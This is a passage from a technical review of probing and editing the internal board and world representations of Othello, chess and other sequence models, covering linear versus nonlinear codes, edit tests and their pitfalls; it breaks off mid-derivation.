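The square vectors give better evidence of shared structure. For each square with k neighbours on the board, the researchers found the k nearest vectors, and about 60% of these belonged to true neighbours. For Othello-GPT, the row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The figure was 24% when the researchers replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, so the statistics of Othello boards and the design of the probe explain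 some of the geometry but not all of it.

The paper also tests whether edits are additive. To change several squares at once, the researchers summed the corresponding changes to the binding matrix, converted the sum back into an activation and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong moves was close to zero. Plain sums of linear probe directions worked equally well, so the result supports additivity but does not favor the tensor form. Because the researchers tried every combination of edit strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for each test position, the result shows only that some combination works in nearly every case, not that one fixed strength does.

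None of this shows that Othello-GPT itself computes with separate parts for squares and owners, and the researchers do not claim that it does. The practical lesson is that a method searching for one direction at a time could find all 192 directions correctly without revealing that they describe 64 squares with the same three labels.

### Circles and magnitudes

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. The weak form is that they represent some features this way. The weak form is hard to refute because it allows exceptions, so counterexamples are mainly evidence against the strong form.

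Engels and colleagues found that language models such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. In an idealised version, day k of the week has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A linear probe can decode the day from these two numbers, because each day has the highest score along its own direction. But moving forward one day requires a rotation rather than adding a fixed vector, because the vector from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the one from Thursday to Friday.

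Lee and colleagues list circles as counterexamples to the strong form. Yao and colleagues consider them compatible with linearity because the feature occupies a flat, two-dimensional part of the activation space. The two groups agree on the geometry but disagree about whether a linear feature has to be one-dimensional.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides a more serious counterexample. It studies gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single vector at each step. The networks had to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. Networks of every size repeated at least 95% of the sequences exactly.

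The natural guess is that each position in the sequence gets its own part of the vector. In the smallest networks, the researchers instead found evidence of a code like

h = s₁e(first symbol) + s₂e(second symbol) + s₃e(third symbol) + …

where e gives each symbol a direction and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ become steadily smaller. The same symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and the size of its contribution indicates its position. To recite the sequence, the network outputs the largest component, subtracts it and goes on to the next. The researchers call this an onion representation.

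These explanations were tested by replacing symbols inside the running vector and checking whether the network then recited the altered sequence. The table gives the share of correct recitations for each running vector size.

| Assumption behind the edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear part for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
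| Separate linear part for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The smallest networks probably use scales because they have too few dimensions for each combination of symbol and position to have a separate direction. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which are hard to separate in 48 or 64 dimensions. The onion code needs only 30 directions.

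On networks of size 64, linear and nonlinear probes designed to read the whole sequence at once both failed, so adding a hidden layer to the probe did not solve the decoding problem as it does for Othello colours. Probes succeeded only if they removed each symbol before reading the next. A researcher who had tried only the usual probes could have concluded that the sequence was missing, even though the network could reproduce it.

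A successful edit can fit more than one account of how a network stores something. In the largest networks (the last row), edits to separate linear parts worked perfectly, but edits based on scales also worked. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scale-based edit is flexible enough to imitate the linear code. They did not test transformers, and onion codes suit reciting a sequence in a fixed order better than representing a board, where any square may matter at any time.

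### Maps that are too powerful

Some codes may be nonlinear, but a search that allows arbitrary nonlinear maps between the network and the variables one expects to find is meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this, and shows that it remains true when researchers check the map with edits.

The argument concerns causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher chooses an invertible function φ, called the alignment map, that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable of the algorithm. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement.

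Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect φ exists for any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and lists of moves are;
- every layer preserves enough information to identify the input;
- some activation at every layer can produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

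The proof relies on φ being able to compute the algorithm's answer from an activation that identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated φ can then select an activation that makes the remaining layers produce this answer, so the algorithm's computation happens in φ rather than in the network.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They tried to align language models with an algorithm that had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps aligned the two almost perfectly even when the models' weights were still random and the models could not do the task. With linear maps, alignment scores followed the model's own performance during training more closely, although they were sometimes higher.

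The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. This suggests testing a map on inputs that differ systematically from those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear code. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, a map somewhat more flexible than a linear one made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

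### A definition of a world model

One response is to decide in advance which maps are simple enough to count. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build their definition on this idea. They split a network into an early part f₁, which turns the input into an activation, and a late part f₂, which turns the activation into an output. The input comes from a world W through an observation function α. The activation contains a world model M if there are functions φ₁ and g such that

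g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

for every state w of the world, at least approximately. In Othello, w is the game, α(w) is the list of moves, φ₁(w) is the board and g is the probe. Both φ₁ and g must belong to classes of simple functions fixed beforehand, such as linear functions for g. Without this restriction, g could do all the work, just like an unrestricted alignment map.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned if no equally simple function can compute it from the input. Garg's results support this for Othello-GPT, since linear models did much better with the activations than with a record of who placed each disc. A world model is emergent if no equally simple function can compute it from the output. An ideal Othello predictor meets this condition because its output identifies only the legal moves, and many boards allow the same moves. A world model is causal if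 some varying aspect of the output depends on the activation through M, and edits test this dependence.

The definition makes disagreements about world models easier to test, but the result still depends on which variables describe the board. If g must be linear, a board labeled "mine" and "yours" qualifies, but one labeled "black" and "white" does not. If g can have a hidden layer, both can qualify, and the definition does not determine which one the network uses.

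## Testing a probe by editing the model's board

If Othello-GPT's later layers use the board that a probe reads, changing that board inside the network should change the model's predictions to the moves that are legal on the edited board. Edits to language models rarely allow such a strict test, because researchers often cannot work out what the output should have become.

### One edit, step by step

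In the sample position, after C4 and C3, Black can play C2, D3, E6 or F5. The disc on D4 is white. An edit experiment on this position has five steps:

1. Choose a square and a new state for it, for example D4 from white to black.
2. Work out the N legal moves on the altered board. Here they are B2, C2, E6, F5 and F6, so N = 5.
3. Run the network on the original moves, and change the activation at the latest move so that the probe reads D4 as black.
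4. Let the remaining layers finish, and take the N moves with the highest scores.
5. Add up the false positives (predicted moves that are illegal on the altered board) and the false negatives (legal moves missing from the prediction).

Suppose the top five moves after the edit are B2, C2, D3, E6 and F5. D3 is a false positive and F6 is a false negative, which makes two errors. With no edit (the null intervention), the top four moves would be C2, D3, E6 and F5, followed by some illegal move. If that move were B3, the false positives would be D3 and B3 and the false negatives would be B2 and F6, which makes four errors.

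Both lists contain N moves, so every false positive comes with a false negative and each wrong move counts twice. The count does not reflect probabilities, so a newly legal move in the top N counts as correct even if it is much less likely than the others. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how far the predictions were from an even spread over the legal moves, and found a similar trend.

### Results on Othello-GPT

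Li and colleagues changed one disc's colour in each of 2,000 cases. Legal play could reach the board in only half of them. They took gradient steps through their nonlinear probe at each layer from 4 to 8. In 1,000 cases, Nanda and colleagues added one vector at each layer. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty".

| Edit | Method | Average errors | Null intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
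| Change a colour, reachable boards | Gradient steps | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Change a colour, unreachable boards | Gradient steps | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Change a colour | Vector addition | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc | Vector addition | 0.02 | 2.73 |

An average of 0.12 errors amounts to six wrong moves in 100 cases, compared with 134 for the null intervention.

Unreachable boards are a demanding test because no training game contains them, so a network that predicted moves by matching the current game to similar ones would have nothing to match. The low error suggests that the later layers work out legal moves from the states of individual squares. However, whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of discs through one square, and those lines can appear in training games even when the whole board is unreachable. Erasing a disc is also a demanding test, because once a player fills a square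 in a real game it never becomes empty again, and the move that filled it is still in the network's input.

Li and colleagues also used edits to explain individual predictions, editing each square in turn and recording how much the probability of a predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it predicts good moves. The method can miss relevant squares, because a move that captures discs along two lines stays legal when an edit breaks one of them, so its probability may not fall.

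### Where to edit

An edit at one layer may not last through later layers. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they changed the colour of the disc on C4 at layer 5, but a probe at layer 6 read the old colour again. The later layers kept the new colour only after further edits. One cause is that the activations at earlier moves still encode the old board. Nanda and colleagues also suggest that the network may repair damage to its own computation, as some language models appear to do.

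The edit must also be made at a suitable layer. The earliest layers have no reliable board to change, and an edit after any of the last few layers leaves the network too little computation to act on the new board. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on variants of Othello, describes an edit after the final layer as "effectively a late output remapping". Such an edit changes the move scores directly, so it can't show whether earlier layers used the board.

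A strong edit at one well-chosen layer can be enough to change the model's moves. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a similar network on 5 million games and changed two discs at once by adding vectors at layer 4. The network then gave almost all its probability to moves that were legal on the altered board. Baldwin also tried replacing the whole activation with one computed from a desired board by running the linear probe backwards, which discards everything in the activation that the probe does not read. In about 28,000 tests, this replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6.

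In another test, Baldwin edited only whose turn it was, not the discs. When the edit came in an early layer, the network recomputed its board over the following layers to match the new player, with some mistakes. The network therefore seems to use the turn to compute the board, which fits the finding that it stores discs as "mine" and "yours".

### Chess: deleting a piece

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) applied the method to chess. Karvonen trained 8-layer and 16-layer transformers to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million games that people had played online. Linear probes then assigned each square one of 13 states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece for either side). The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

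For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square from the network's activations. The network then produced five moves, and Karvonen checked whether each was legal on a board without the piece. In the larger network, 92.0% of these moves were legal, compared with 40.5% without the edit, mainly because the unedited network kept moving the piece that Karvonen had removed from the board.

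A network could score well on this test just by not moving the deleted piece, since most other moves are legal with or without it. Karvonen's edit did more than stop the network from moving that piece. Only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% (92.0 − 85.4) must have been legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen moving onto the vacated square.

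### Chess: changing the players' skill

Karvonen also trained probes to tell whether a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained one. To edit skill, Karvonen took the difference between the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, then added it to the network's activations or subtracted it from them. The table gives the larger network's win rate over 5,000 games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish.

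| Starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The edit may improve play after random moves by counteracting the network's tendency to predict more weak moves. Random moves look like weak play (the skill probe classified 99.4% of games with them as low-skill), and a network trained to continue games would predict more of the same. The gains are better evidence than the losses, because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse.

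The evidence for skill is still weaker than the evidence for the board. Karvonen could check the skill edit only through average results, because the rules determine which moves become legal when a piece disappears but not which move a player rated 200 points higher would choose. The averaged activations also worked better than the probe's directions. The win rates are therefore better evidence that the network represents skill than that the probe reads it correctly.

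### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders as editors

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) reports a similar deletion test on a 12-layer chess transformer, with nearly half a million edits. The score was the share of the network's probability that went to legal continuations. The paper compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features.

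With no edit, the model put 99.7% of its probability on continuations that were legal on the original board, but only 41.0% on continuations that were legal once the favoured piece was missing. Linear probe edits raised the second figure to 88.8%. Edits derived from the autoencoders, either by training a probe on the learned features or by averaging the features with and without a given piece on the square, scored about 41%, hardly better than no edit. Probes on the autoencoder features also read the board poorly, so it is not surprising that edits based on them failed.

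As a control, the researchers added random vectors of the same length as the probe edits. The network's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vectors but only 0.05% of the time with the probe edits, so the size of the change cannot explain the difference.

The researchers also added the activation from six tokens later in the game. This left 62.0% of the probability on continuations that were legal on the later board and 55.0% on those legal on the original one. The result is weak evidence about patching in general, because they mixed two positions by adding the later activation to the existing one instead of replacing the existing one.

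As in Othello, the best layers for reading the board differed from the best layers for editing it: the probe was most accurate at layers 7 and 8, while edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. A researcher who edits only where the probe is most accurate may underestimate how much the network uses the board.

### When the output merely changes

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two networks that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong by predicting future frames. The ground truth, such as the positions of the ball and paddle, comes from the console's memory. In Breakout, linear probes on one of the networks, a transformer called IRIS, accounted for 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and over 99% for the paddle. A linear probe on the raw pixels did just as well for the paddle but failed completely for the ball, so only the ball result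 shows that the network extracted something a linear probe could not read from the image.

Zhang then shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concluded that the network uses the probed facts. This conclusion is too strong, because Zhang measured how much the predictions changed but not whether the ball appeared in its new position. Larger shifts along many unrelated directions would probably also change the predictions more, and Zhang did not test random directions for comparison. A fairer test would compare the predicted frame with the intended position.

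Controls can show whether an edit transfers specific content. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and patched a language model's activation for one board into its run on the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Patching in an activation from an unrelated board changed the prediction in only 12 cases, so disruption alone does not explain the result.

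*The Weight of Silence* (2026) adds that different ways of damaging a network have different side effects. Its chess model has four extra positions for unwritten reasoning. Deleting them also shortens the sequence, so a further test removes their content but keeps the length. Another test fills them with zeros. The model never encounters this input in training, so the test measures its tolerance of unfamiliar input more than its use of the content.

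### Side effects and abnormal activations

Even when the output changes as the rules require, the edit may have altered more than one square. In Baldwin's example, changing A1 from white to black should not have changed the legal moves. But the edit also turned B2 black in the board the probe read, and the network then gave a low probability to B4, a legal move. The directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, either in the network itself or because the probe had learned that the two squares tend to match. Karvonen likewise found that deleting a pawn on C2 made other pawns less distinct.

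Li and colleagues tried to prevent such side effects by adding a penalty for changing other squares:

L = L(edited square) + β L(all other squares)

They tried ten values of β. In this comparison, the average was 0.22 errors without the penalty and ranged erratically from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, so the penalty did not clearly help.

An edit can also produce an activation that no real input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose that all normal activations lie within distance r of some centre. Measured from the centre, one is (r, 0) and another is (0, r). A researcher who combines the first number of one with the second number of the other gets (r, r), at a distance of

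√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

and outside the normal range. The researchers also found abnormal activations in language models with three common editing methods.

Abnormal activations created by an edit are harmless if the rest of the network ignores the abnormal part. But they may also trigger a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger and still produce the expected answer. For reachable Othello boards, researchers can partly check for this by comparing the edited activation with activations from games that reach the altered board. They can't do this for unreachable boards, because no game reaches them, even though these boards are the best for ruling out the possibility that the model memorised positions.

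### Strength tuned on the test

Most of these edits require choosing a strength and a set of layers, and researchers often pick the values that work best. Li and colleagues, for example, report results for the starting layer that gave the fewest errors on their own test cases. Karvonen's best edits gave about 92% legal moves with one strength for all positions. The figure rose to about 98% when Karvonen tried several strengths for each position and kept one that worked.

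The higher figure shows that a suitable edit nearly always exists, but finding it required knowing the right answer. A fair estimate of how well an edit works on new positions would require choosing its strength and layers on separate games. Random directions should get the same amount of tuning, since the best of many attempts may succeed by luck. The tests of tensor product probes described earlier had a similar weakness.

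### More than one route to a move

A successful edit shows that the model's board can affect its output, but the network may have other ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the first at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares needed to make the moves legal.

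Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule may often predict legal moves well enough. Yet edits after move 30 worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 for the null intervention. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms operate in parallel, or that early layers make a rough prediction which later layers refine using the board. The edits do not measure how much each mechanism contributes to an ordinary prediction.

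### Removing a fact

A different way to test use is to remove a fact and see whether performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, removed from the activations everything it could read, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier could barely beat always guessing the most common answer. Each step replaces x with Px, where P is chosen so that

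WPx = 0

for the classifier's weights W.

Removing many directions harms a network regardless of what they encode, so a control experiment removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how accurately probes read each property, and how accurately BERT predicted words after each kind of removal. BERT could see the words it was predicting in this test, and it got about 94% right with nothing removed.

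| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

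Probes could read where phrases begin and end, but removing this information did no harm. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing it lowered its score by at most 1.5 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is too few to establish a general rule. The grammatical-role result is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much harm.

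As in Othello, later layers could restore what an edit had removed. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it. Good performance after a removal therefore doesn't show that the network made no use of the information, because later layers may have rebuilt it.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, in two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than using the removal method on the property. Two more precise methods avoided this problem and made it easier to restore performance by supplying the missing property.

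Removal is also harder to check in a board game. A square such as D4 must be black, white or empty, so a board where it is none of these has no correct list of moves.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure whether an edit changed what it was meant to change and left the rest alone. They train separate validation probes on different data from the probes used for editing. Completeness compares a validation probe's reading of the edited fact, P̂, with the intended reading, P*:

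completeness = 1 − d(P̂, P*)

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a probe gives black a probability of 0.9 after the edit to D4, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity compares the readings of a fact that should stay the same:

selectivity = 1 − d(P after, P before) / m

where m is the largest change possible from the original reading. This is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang, which compares real and random labels. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low.

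Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [locks] the door". The edit should change whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural and leave the other noun ("keys") alone. These are the scores at the last layer for four of the methods:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear edit) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
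| FGSM (gradient edit) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (removal, used in amnesic probing) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so their results differ because AlterRep changes the fact instead of removing it, as INLP does. Gradient edits were more reliable than linear edits in layers 1 to 9, but less reliable in the last three layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied these measures to two other language models, and its own editing method reached perfect completeness on both.

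The scores still depend on probes. Canby and colleagues note that validation probes are never trained on edited activations, which may partly explain the low scores for removal. An edit may also change a validation probe's output without affecting the rest of the network.

Average selectivity could also hide a serious side effect in Othello. If an edit to A1 completely flips B2 and leaves the other 62 squares unchanged, the average is 62/63, or about 0.98, but the network may still treat a legal move as illegal.

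## When a state can be read but not edited

Editing a network's internal board state usually works in standard Othello, but it fails in some layers, in some networks and under some rules, even where a probe reads the board almost perfectly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reported early cases among Othello networks trained with one to eight layers.

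In their eight-layer network, linear probes with relative labels classified 90.8% of squares correctly after the first layer and 99.5% after each of the last three. To test edits, they took a position with two possible next moves and ran the network on one of them. They then replaced the activation with one computed from the board that the other move would have produced. If the edit works, the network's move scores should resemble those it gives after the other move. In 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had almost no effect in the last two layers, although the probes were most accurate there.

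One-layer networks gave a similar result. The smallest, with a single attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones, but edits did not steer the predictions. A network with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the eight-layer network did.

Hazineh and colleagues concluded that shallow networks represent the board without using it to choose moves. The failed edits are weak evidence for this, because an edit affects only later computation. In a one-layer network, the layer may have already used the board before the edit, and only the final weights come after it. Those weights compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum over squares can determine whether a move outflanks a line of discs.

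Brodjian and colleagues later found where an eight-layer network finishes reading the moves. When they stopped layers 7 and 8 from attending to earlier positions, the prediction loss rose by only 0.013 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss). The increase was 0.076 when the restriction began at layer 6 and more than 0.25 when it began at layer 5 or earlier. Edits worked best after layers 4 and 5, and the later layers seem to use the finished board representation to predict moves.

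### The same network under different rules

To find out what makes a board editable, Brodjian and colleagues kept the architecture, the amount of data and the analysis fixed and changed the rules of Othello. They trained one network on the standard game and three on simpler variants:

- In adjacent placement with flips, a player may put a disc next to any disc of their own colour, including diagonally. Outflanked discs still flip, but only 0.27 of them per move, compared with 2.2 in the standard game.
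- In adjacent placement without flips, discs never change colour.
- In standard placement without flips, a move must still outflank a disc, but nothing turns over.

Under the last set of rules, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square alone determines its colour. The starting discs alternate in colour along rows and columns, so a new disc can outflank only one neighbour, and it lands two squares from another disc of its own colour. Discs on a diagonal all have the same colour, so a new disc cannot outflank anything diagonally.

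The researchers took 1,000 games per variant, changed the colour of one disc after move 20, and kept only cases in which this changed the legal moves. They compared three editors, where s* is the board they wanted:

- The pseudoinverse editor computes x′ = x + αW⁺(s* − Wx − b), where W and b are the linear probe's weights and offset. With α = 1, this is the smallest change that makes the probe read s* exactly.
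- The gradient editor takes 100 steps through a nonlinear probe, at a chosen layer and again at later ones, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues did.
- The inverse map computes x′ = g(s*), where g is a small network trained to predict activations from boards. It discards the old activation entirely.

They scored each edit on the squares whose legality should change:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

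Here d_new is the distance between the network's prediction and the correct prediction for the edited board, and d_old is the corresponding distance for the original board. The index runs from −1, where the prediction still matches the original board, to +1, where it matches the edited one.

In the sample position, turning D4 black makes D3 illegal and B2 and F6 legal. The correct probabilities for D3, B2 and F6 change from (0.25, 0, 0) to (0, 0.2, 0.2). If the edited network gives (0.05, 0.15, 0.15), its distance is 0.29 from the old values and 0.09 from the new ones, and the index is about +0.54.

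A second score, Edit Fidelity, covers all squares, so it also accounts for damage elsewhere on the board. It is the fraction of the prediction error, measured against the edited board, that the edit removes. It is 1 if the prediction becomes perfect, 0 if it doesn't improve, and negative if it gets worse. An edit counts as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

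The table gives the index, with fidelity in brackets. Probe skill is the share of errors a linear probe avoids compared with always guessing each square's most common state.

| Rules | Probe skill, list of moves | Probe skill, network | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 (0.70) | +0.83 (0.72) | +0.81 (0.62) |
| Adjacent, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 (0.17) | −0.06 (0.21) | +0.66 (0.49) |
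| Adjacent, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 (0.19) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.03 (0.26) |
| Standard, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 (0.00) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.93 (−0.01) |

Probes read two of the boards best, and no editor could change either one. The high probe scores have little to do with training, because without flips a linear probe reads the board equally well from the list of moves. On the fixed checkerboard, even probes on an untrained network scored 1.000. Tuning does not explain the pattern either, since no score changed by more than 0.1 when the researchers chose layers and strengths on separate cases.

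It is unsurprising that edits fail on the fixed checkerboard, because the network never encounters a disc of the wrong colour for its square. With adjacent placement and no flips, the legal moves do depend on colour, and further tests showed that edits can work. Without flips, the moves determine how many discs each side has, so no game can reach a board with one disc's colour changed. The researchers therefore swapped the colours of two discs to get boards that a game could reach. The inverse map then succeeded, with an index of +0.88, while the probe-based editors still failed.

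Unreachable boards explain only part of the problem. An inverse map trained only on activations at move 20 also succeeded on single colour changes, again scoring +0.88. The same map scored +0.86 at move 18 but −0.22 at move 19, when the other player is to move. This network's colours can be edited, but their encoding apparently depends on whose turn it is and changes during the game. A failed edit may therefore be due to the editing method as much as to the network.

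### A world of moving discs

Brodjian and colleagues ran the same comparison in Rayworld, a simulated world with continuous positions. Two discs of different brightness move in straight lines at constant speed. An observer sends out 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits neither. A frame is therefore a row of 128 numbers, and the network learns to predict the next frame from the earlier ones. The true state is eight numbers, which give the position and velocity of each disc. An edit moves one disc to a new position, and the simulator computes the correct next frame.

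A linear probe explained 87% of the variation in the state, compared with 31% when applied directly to the frames. But editing along the probes failed, with an index of −0.10 for the pseudoinverse and −0.16 for gradient steps. At full strength, the pseudoinverse edit changed the probe's output to exactly the new position but barely changed the predicted frame. Editing with the inverse map succeeded, with an index of +0.59 and a fidelity of 0.66.

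The inverse map could work even if the network does not store positions. When the researchers applied the network's final weights directly to the activations after each layer, they got a rough version of the next frame after layer 3 and most of it after layer 5. They suggest that the early layers shift the recent frames and the later layers refine the result, without the network ever computing where the discs are. If so, the inverse map works because it has learned which partly formed frame goes with each position.

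Results from probes trained on a different description of the discs fit this account. In a version with only eight rays, replacing disc positions with categories based on which rays each disc covers raised the gradient editor's index from −0.07 to +0.46. Evenly spaced position categories also raised it, to between +0.35 and +0.39, so part of the gain comes from using categories of any kind.

All these scores concern only the next frame. In a smaller test, an inverse-map edit had an index of +0.61 at first but −0.63 one step later, because a transformer rereads the earlier frames, which still show the disc on its old path. A recurrent network carries one hidden state forward. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained such a network on two colliding objects. A single edit to an object's velocity, confined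 to four dimensions of a 192-dimensional state, persisted through the next 12 steps. But the training data included altered trajectories as well as ordinary ones, and edits to position failed the controls for specificity.

### The smallest state that predicts

Brodjian and colleagues explain these results with the causal state, the smallest summary of the past that is enough for prediction. Training does not reward a network for making distinctions that the causal state leaves out. In Othello on the fixed checkerboard, the occupied squares and the player to move determine everything that can follow, so the causal state does not include colour as a separate fact. In standard Othello, by contrast, the legal moves depend on the colours, which are a complicated function of the moves so far, so it helps to compute the board once and use it for every prediction.

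The explanation is less complete for adjacent placement without flips, where colour still matters. The causal state determines what information a network must be able to recover, but not where the network stores it. Without flips, a disc's colour depends only on who played it, which a transformer can look up in the earlier moves. The colours may therefore never all be stored in the one activation that the editors change. Consistent with this, the inverse map's index rose from −0.03 to +0.40 when the researchers also applied the edit at the sequence position where the disc was played.

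The explanation also predicts how to make a network more editable. If the future depends on an outside input u, such as a camera's viewpoint, two histories h and h′ share a causal state only if

P(future | h, u) = P(future | h′, u) for every possible u

Two arrangements of discs that look alike from one side may look different from another, so a network that must handle any viewpoint has to distinguish them.

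To test this, the researchers drew each frame from a new viewpoint and gave the network that viewpoint only after it had computed an activation. The step that predicted the next frame could attend only to that activation. In the eight-ray world, the pseudoinverse editor's index for positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55, and the gradient editor's rose from −0.07 to +0.42. Both editors now met the standard for success. With 128 rays, their indices reached only +0.20 and +0.14.

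When the prediction step could attend to the whole history, the gain disappeared, as the theory predicts. Showing five fixed viewpoints in every frame also made positions easier to read but no easier to edit. The experiment did not include a network with restricted attention and a single viewpoint. The restriction alone might account for some of the gain, since it forces all the information through one activation.

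### Why regression can favour an unused direction

Even if a network uses a fact, a probe for that fact may find a direction the network doesn't use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports possible cases in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes decoded many facts about the task from the networks' internal states. But removing the probes' directions affected the answers about as little as removing random directions, and much less than editing the whole state did.

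Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how the fitting of a probe can produce such directions. Their analysis applies to regression, in which a linear probe predicts a number such as a birth year. They first rotate the activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated with one another. The weight for each coordinate can then be found separately. If a coordinate takes the values z₁, …, zₙ and the target takes the values f₁, …, fₙ, all measured from their averages, the best weight w minimises

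Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With λ > 0 it is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ

and dividing both sides by n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

In a finite sample, even a coordinate unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically about σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Without a penalty, its weight is therefore about

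w ≈ σ_f / (σ_z √n)

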